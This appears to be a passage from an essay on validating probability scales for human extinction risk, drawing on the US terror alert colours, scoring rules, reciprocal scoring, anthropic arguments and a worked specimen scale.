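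Words are also easier to read, and people think in them. When Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to reason aloud about why a man was sneezing, they used almost no numbers. The researchers concluded that an explanation should give both words and numbers, and their program produced sentences such as "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)". The reader can use whichever is more helpful and, over time, learn what the writer means by the phrase. Wintle's experiment supports putting the number in the sentence itself.

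For extinction, the number has to convey most of the information, because the available words are all the lowest terms on their lists. A sentence in this style might read "extinction from this cause is exceptionally unlikely (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 by 2100)". Readers who prefer words will remember "exceptionally unlikely", and anyone who has to compare two dangers can use the range in brackets.

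## What would validate a scale

A phrase with a range printed beside it tells readers what the phrase is supposed to mean. Whether they read it that way, and whether the range is right, are matters for evidence. To validate a scale, its publisher has to answer four separate questions:

| Question | Test | Measure | The scale fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do readers recover the intended probability? | Show a published reading to a random sample of its audience and ask for the event, the period and the probability | Share of answers inside the intended range | Fewer than 80% are inside it |
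| Do independent panels choose the same setting? | Draw two or more panels by lot, give them the same evidence and forbid contact | Typical gap between their settings | The gap is as large as the scale's usual moves |
| Does the setting respond to changes in risk? | Give panels pairs of simulated situations in which the designer has changed the danger by a known factor | Share of pairs in the right order, and the size of the moves | More than one pair in five is in the wrong order, or the setting rises more readily than it falls |
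| Are the probabilities calibrated? | Compare many past readings with what happened | How often events occurred at each stated probability | The observed count had less than a 5% chance if the readings were right |

The cut-offs are conventions, and a publisher should fix them before seeing any results. The first cut-off is demanding: even the best format in Wintle's experiment with intelligence terms would fail it, because only 66% of answers fell in the official range.

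A scale can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. Even if every probability is ten times too high, readers may understand the readings, panels with the same training may agree, and the setting may rise and fall with the danger.

The second test would be easy to run. The Bulletin could randomly split its board in two, give both halves the same papers and compare the clock times they choose. If one half chose 80 seconds and the other 95, nobody should read much into the four-second move of January 2026.

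### The US terror alert system

In March 2002 a presidential directive created the Homeland Security Advisory System, a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorist attacks in the United States. Green meant a low risk, blue general, yellow significant, orange high and red severe. None of the levels specified a probability, a time period or a size of attack. The directive also defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its gravity, so a colour could change because an attack had become more likely or because it would do more damage. The first test could not be applied to this scale because there was no intended probability for readers to recover.

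GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security had not written down how it assessed intelligence or decided on a threat level. Officials listed their criteria, such as whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific and imminent, but called the process "inherently judgmental and subjective". Such work always involves judgement, but without a written procedure, nobody could give a second panel the same task and see whether it chose the same level.

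GAO also sent questionnaires to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories. Many of those that replied had first learned of a change in the level from the news media, and they had generally received no specific information about the threat. Most of the federal agencies said they kept security high whatever the colour, so an orange alert changed little for them.

Up to GAO's review, the national level had been yellow except for five periods of orange totaling 98 days. But the Associated Press (2009) reported that the level had not changed since 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security put airlines on red and then orange after a plot to blow up jetliners was discovered. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the level had never gone down to green or blue. In November 2010 the department still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

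In the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Frances Townsend, co-chair of the task force that reviewed the system that year, reported its members' sense that the level goes up but "doesn't necessarily have a system for going down". One council member said that big cities had effectively been at a permanent orange, which undermined the importance of the status. A constant colour would be right if the danger were constant, but a scale with no system for lowering the level fails the third test, because its reading depends on the last scare as well as on the present danger.

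The task force thought the system had worked reasonably well for police and other first responders, who were in constant contact with the department, but poorly for the public. Its members split evenly on whether to keep colours or any other graded levels. They agreed that if the levels stayed, the department would need written criteria for changing them and a protocol for applying those criteria to new information. According to a passage reprinted by Security Debrief, they also found that the system had no dedicated staff to run it in a crisis.

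Politicians were harsher about the colour-coded alerts. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Applauds Decision to End Color Coded Alert System* (2011), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said the colours had "taught Americans to be scared, not prepared". He said the public rarely knew why the level had risen, what to do or for how long. ASIS International's *Napolitano Announces New Terror Alert System, Acknowledges Public's Role in Preventing Attacks* (2011) covers the speech in which Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, retired the colours. The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) promised more detailed and complete information in their place.

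Nobody could have checked the colours for calibration, even with percentages attached. Suppose an orange alert had meant a 20% chance of an attack, and no attack came. The threat might have been false, or extra patrols might have stopped the attackers. GAO notes that a specific warning may also lead terrorists to change their tactics or targets. Any warning that people act on has this problem, including warnings of extinction, which are meant to prompt action.

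### How many trials a small probability needs

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. A run without any event counts against a claimed p at the 5% level once that chance drops below 0.05, which requires

n > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If a claimed probability of 1% per trial is right, it takes 299 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. For a claimed 0.1% it takes 2,995, and for any small probability p the number is about 3/p. If the claim is 1% per century, 299 trials would take 29,900 years, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout. Asking more people doesn't help, because a thousand forecasts about the same century can be checked against only one outcome.

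Those figures apply to claims that are too high, whereas refuting a claim that is too low requires events to occur. Two or more events in 299 trials would count against a claimed probability of 0.1%, since that many would occur only 3.7% of the time if the claim were right. If the true probability were 1%, this test would detect the error about 80% of the time. Astronomers can collect this many trials by following many asteroids.

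Extinction forecasts can't be checked against a record of outcomes. If extinction happens, nobody is left to score the forecast, and until it happens the trial is unfinished. Even a century of survival would barely help us choose between forecasts. A forecast of a 1% chance of extinction per century gives survival a 99% probability, and a forecast of 0.1% gives it 99.9%, so survival would favour the second by a factor of only 1.009.

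### Sandberg's estimate for nuclear war

An analyst who supplies a starting belief can make an estimate even from a record without events. In his 2015 essay in The Conversation, Anders Sandberg put the chance of nuclear war at 1.4% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 5.1%. He gave only the result, but it is easy to derive.

Let p be the unknown chance of nuclear war in any one year, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. This is a uniform prior, the prior being what someone believes before looking at the record. The chance of 70 years without nuclear war, from 1945 to 2015, is (1 − p)^70. Values of p that make such a record likely gain weight, and the rest lose it. Scaled so that the weights add up to one, the new distribution is 71(1 − p)^70, and its average is

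∫₀¹ p × 71(1 − p)^70 dp = 1/72, or 1.4%

The probability that p lies below some value x is now 1 − (1 − x)^71. Setting this to 2.5% and 97.5% gives the ends of Sandberg's interval. With the 81 years to 2026, the same method gives an estimate for p of 1/83, or 1.2%.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, that the years are independent, and that the only relevant evidence is whether a war happened. It therefore leaves out every near miss, including the one aboard the submarine B-59. The count also has to start after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If 1945 counted as a year with a nuclear war, the estimate for 2015 would nearly double, to 2/73 or 2.7%.

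The uniform prior matters even more. It implies an even chance of nuclear war in the first year and only a 1 in 71 chance of getting through all 70, which few people can have believed in 1945. If we instead spread the prior evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 in a million up to certainty, the same 70 years give an average of 0.16% a year, about a ninth of Sandberg's figure. We can't tell from the record which prior is better.

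Converting the estimate to a longer period also requires accounting for uncertainty in p. If p were known to be 1/72, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years would be 75%. Averaging over the whole distribution of p gives 1 − 71/171, or 58%, because the low values of p leave a good chance of a century without nuclear war.

Sandberg did not want readers to rely on his figure of 1.4%. He wrote that it sounds very exact although it depends on a list of suspect assumptions, at least one of which is probably wrong. For dangers that depend on human behaviour, he called the normal kinds of probability estimate "actively misleading", partly because predictions can change what people do. He suggested comparing what we know with an acceptable risk and calling the nuclear risk "unacceptably high". That avoids false precision, but it still requires a number for the acceptable risk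 and some idea of whether the actual risk exceeds it.

### Why survival is weak evidence about extinction

Most imaginable nuclear wars would leave somebody to record them, so years without one are fair evidence about their rate. Years without extinction may not be evidence about the extinction rate, because anybody around to count them has survived, whatever the rate is. Suppose one theory puts the extinction rate at 1% a year since 1945 and another at 0.01%. The chance of surviving 81 years is 44% on the first theory and 99% on the second, which would ordinarily favour the second by more than two to one. But if observers were guaranteed to find that they had survived, that observation can't favour either theory.

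*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applies this reasoning to the whole planet. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but the paper argues that this doesn't rule out a universe in which a typical region is sterilised every 10,000 years and ours has been extremely lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers would have noticed if one had.

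This check does not cover vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, because the bubble of destruction would expand at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If space were often sterilised, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. They therefore multiply the rate at which habitable planets form at time t by exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. The Earth's late formation then implies, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising catastrophes happen on average at most once every 1.1 billion years.

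Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed five billion years after the Big Bang has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that formed after nine billion. If both need that long to produce observers, catastrophes reduce the proportion of early and late planets that produce them equally, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. The factor exp(−t/τ) is justified only if a catastrophe before a planet formed would also have prevented it from forming, which isn't true of asteroid impacts because they can only destroy planets that already exist.

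The objection defeats the formation-date argument for asteroids, black holes and most of the other dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. The argument still seems to work for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not planets had formed there. In their longer paper, Tegmark and Bostrom need the argument mainly for vacuum decay.

Even a valid bound of this kind would be of little use for an extinction scale, because it covers only catastrophes unrelated to human activity that permanently sterilise the planet. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes, and any natural disaster that would kill every human but leave bacteria alive.

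An upper bound on a risk is also different from an estimate of it. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined claims that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State could not destroy the Earth. One group of physicists had derived an upper limit of 2 in 100 million for ten years of operation, and concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But over that time, a risk at the limit would add up to a cumulative hazard of 1, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The true risk could also be zero. A scale that displayed the limit as its reading would present a risk that the evidence can't rule out as if it were someone's estimate.

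### A score that rewards zero

Forecasting tournaments need a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A proper rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), is proper. Someone who believes that an event has probability p and reports q expects a penalty of

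(1 − p)q² + p(1 − q)²

which is smallest when q = p. For extinction, the second term disappears because nobody collects the penalty. What remains is (1 − p)q², and that is smallest at q = 0, whatever p is. A forecaster who privately believes in a 90% chance of extinction still does best by reporting zero.

Anyone who thinks the risk is small has little temptation to report zero. Someone who honestly reports 1% expects to lose 0.0001 points compared with reporting zero, or ten cents if a point were worth $1,000. Most people would pay that to be honest, and many forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave figures well above zero. But the score still can't reward extra research as it usually would, because careful and careless forecasters have the same reason to report zero.

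Scoring can go wrong on ordinary questions too. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open and several related platforms is not proper, so an honest forecast doesn't always get the best expected score. Anyone using a platform's track record as evidence for a scale should first check which scoring rule the platform used.

### Smaller disasters and intermediate steps

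Researchers can check a panel's calibration on disasters that do happen, such as epidemics. A good record would show that the panel can estimate the probability of rare events with a known history. To apply that record to extinction, we have to assume that the panel is equally good when there is no history to draw on.

The 2022 tournament has too few resolved questions to test that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38. Even if all of them had been independent questions about rare disasters, and none of the disasters had happened, they would have ruled out only claimed probabilities above 7.6%.

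Forecasting records can also mislead because a short, quiet test period favours forecasters who give low estimates, whether or not those estimates are right. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Applied to extinction, that rule would predict survival every year and be right until the year extinction happened.

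Another approach is to score forecasts of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of early-warning indicators that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and only weakly with one another. They give three examples that experts nominated in 2015 for a scenario in which AI severely disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. Scores on such indicators can show whether a forecaster understands the early steps toward a catastrophe.

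In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, anyone who had trusted the two groups equally would favour the experts' view of AI by nine to one. If he doesn't, they would favour the superforecasters' view by only 1.09 to one, because both groups expected that outcome.

Neither result would settle how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Two people can agree on the chance of every earlier step and still differ a hundredfold on the last one, and then we can't tell from the earlier outcomes which of them is right. To use those outcomes to judge estimates of extinction, we have to assume that whoever was right about the early steps is also right about the last.

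### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median. Scores are available within days, even for a question about the next century, and reporting zero no longer earns the best score unless the other team's median is also zero.

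A study in June 2021 tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes could be checked. It asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One random group competed for $100 prizes on ordinary accuracy. A second competed on reciprocal scoring, which rewards closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group was told that its prizes would be drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

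For events a few weeks away, people who try to predict good forecasters' answers are about as accurate as people who try to predict the events themselves. But the superforecasters in this experiment were competing on real outcomes, so the people predicting them had a target that was tied to the truth. On an extinction question, both teams predict each other, without real outcomes to tie either team's answers to the truth.

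Karger and colleagues see part of this problem. They imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. The three could agree on 500 million after serious modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero with no work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. The solution is to include at least one person the others know is diligent. If everybody also expects diligent people to reach the same answer, the only stable outcome is that all three do the work.

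Forecasters might also leave out something that only they know, since the other team's forecast won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping team membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on answers in advance.

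Shared bias is harder to fix. The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster receives a noisy signal whose average is the truth, so the errors cancel out across a large group. For extinction, we can't assume this, because we are trying to find out whether the average is anywhere near the truth. Two teams of people like the graduates in the institute's survey would score well under reciprocal scoring by predicting 5% when the question asks for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asks for odds after a list of examples.

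The 2022 tournament also scored people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That would support the lower figures if people who are good at predicting others were also good at predicting the distant future. But people may simply assume that others think as they do, in which case those with typical views would score well.

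Karger and colleagues themselves call such scores imperfect proxies. They would trust the scores only where they reduce random variation or systematic bias, or help predict outcomes that can be checked. They suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some quick feedback while the real answer is decades away.

### Consistency across windows and units

Some errors can be found without observing any outcome. Suppose a publisher randomly divides a panel into three groups. The first estimates a 0.1% chance of extinction within ten years, the second estimates a 0.1% chance within a century, and the third estimates that the chance will take 500 years to reach 0.1%. The first two answers are consistent only if all of the century's risk falls in the first decade, and the third contradicts both. The groups have to be separate because someone who sees all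 three questions can calculate answers that agree.

AI researchers failed this kind of check. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years in one question format and within 34 years in the other. The graduates' answers to the extinction question were much further apart.

If someone's answers for different time windows and units are inconsistent, at least one answer is wrong, whatever we assume about extinction. Consistency shows much less, because anyone can invent an annual rate and use the constant-hazard formula to calculate matching answers for every window and unit. We can treat consistency as a sign of accuracy only if we assume that people whose answers are consistent have also thought harder about the danger.

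### A specimen scale

The following scale is invented, but a university or a forecasting organisation could run it. Its readings normally lie between 0 and 6, and each one-point increase represents a tenfold increase in probability.

- Event: no human being is alive anywhere on the last day of the window. People who exist only as computer emulations don't count as alive.
- Window: 100 years from 1 January of the year of publication, with a second reading for the first ten years.
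- Conditions: all causes together, allowing for whatever prevention the panellists expect, including any effect of the scale itself.
- Whose probability: the median of 200 people, half of them specialists and half forecasters with strong short-range records. The publisher assigns them by lot to two panels of 100 that have no contact.
- Function: p = 10^(L − 6), where L is the reading, and in reverse L = 6 + log₁₀ p.
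- Uncertainty: the range that contains the middle half of the 200 answers. Half of each panel answers in percentages and half in the form "1 in N", and the publisher prints the median for each format.
- Updating: both panels receive the same evidence every January and answer afresh. A quarter of the members can call an extra round at any time. The publisher reports separately how returning members changed their answers.

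A published notice might read: "Level 3.5 means a 0.3% chance (1 in 316) that no human will be alive in 100 years. The middle half of answers ranged from 0.03% to 3%. The chance of this happening within ten years is 0.05%. Nobody has been able to check these figures against outcomes."

The publisher could immediately test how people read this notice by showing it to 1,000 members of the public. The notice would pass if at least 80% gave a probability between 0.1% and 1% and named the right event and period. A pass is far from certain even though the notice prints the answer, because Wintle's best format also printed the answer and some readers still got it wrong.

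A reasonable limit for disagreement between panels is half a step, or a factor of about three. If answers are spread as widely as in the specimen notice and roughly follow a bell curve on this scale, two panels of 100 from the same pool would differ by more than that about one time in 17 by chance. Two panels of 20 would do so about two times in five. Agreement would show that the reading doesn't depend on which panellists are drawn from the pool, but it wouldn't show that the pool was well chosen. The choice of pool can matter more than this limit allows, since the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% in the 2022 tournament are 0.8 steps apart.

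The same half-step limit should apply to the two answer formats. Changing the format and examples moved the graduates' median by 5.9 steps. If the panellists' answers shift by one step or more, the publisher should withhold the single reading and print both medians.

Responsiveness can be tested only where the true risk is known. Karger and colleagues propose simulated worlds as practice for judging probabilities below 1%, and these could also be used to test a scale. The publisher would give two panels one simulation each, with the risk ten times higher in one than in the other, and later swap them. The panels' readings should differ by about one step, with the higher reading for the riskier simulation. After the swap, one panel's reading should fall as readily as the other's rises.

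Calibration can be tested only on events other than extinction. The panels could use the same scale to rate 300 independent risks that resolve within a year, such as the failure of a particular dam or an outbreak above a set size in a particular country. If they rate each at level 4, or 1%, about three should happen. If 1% were right, the chance of no events would be below 5%, and so would the chance of seven or more. A panel that passed could say that its level 4 means about 1% for dams and outbreaks, but the extinction notice would still need its last sentence.
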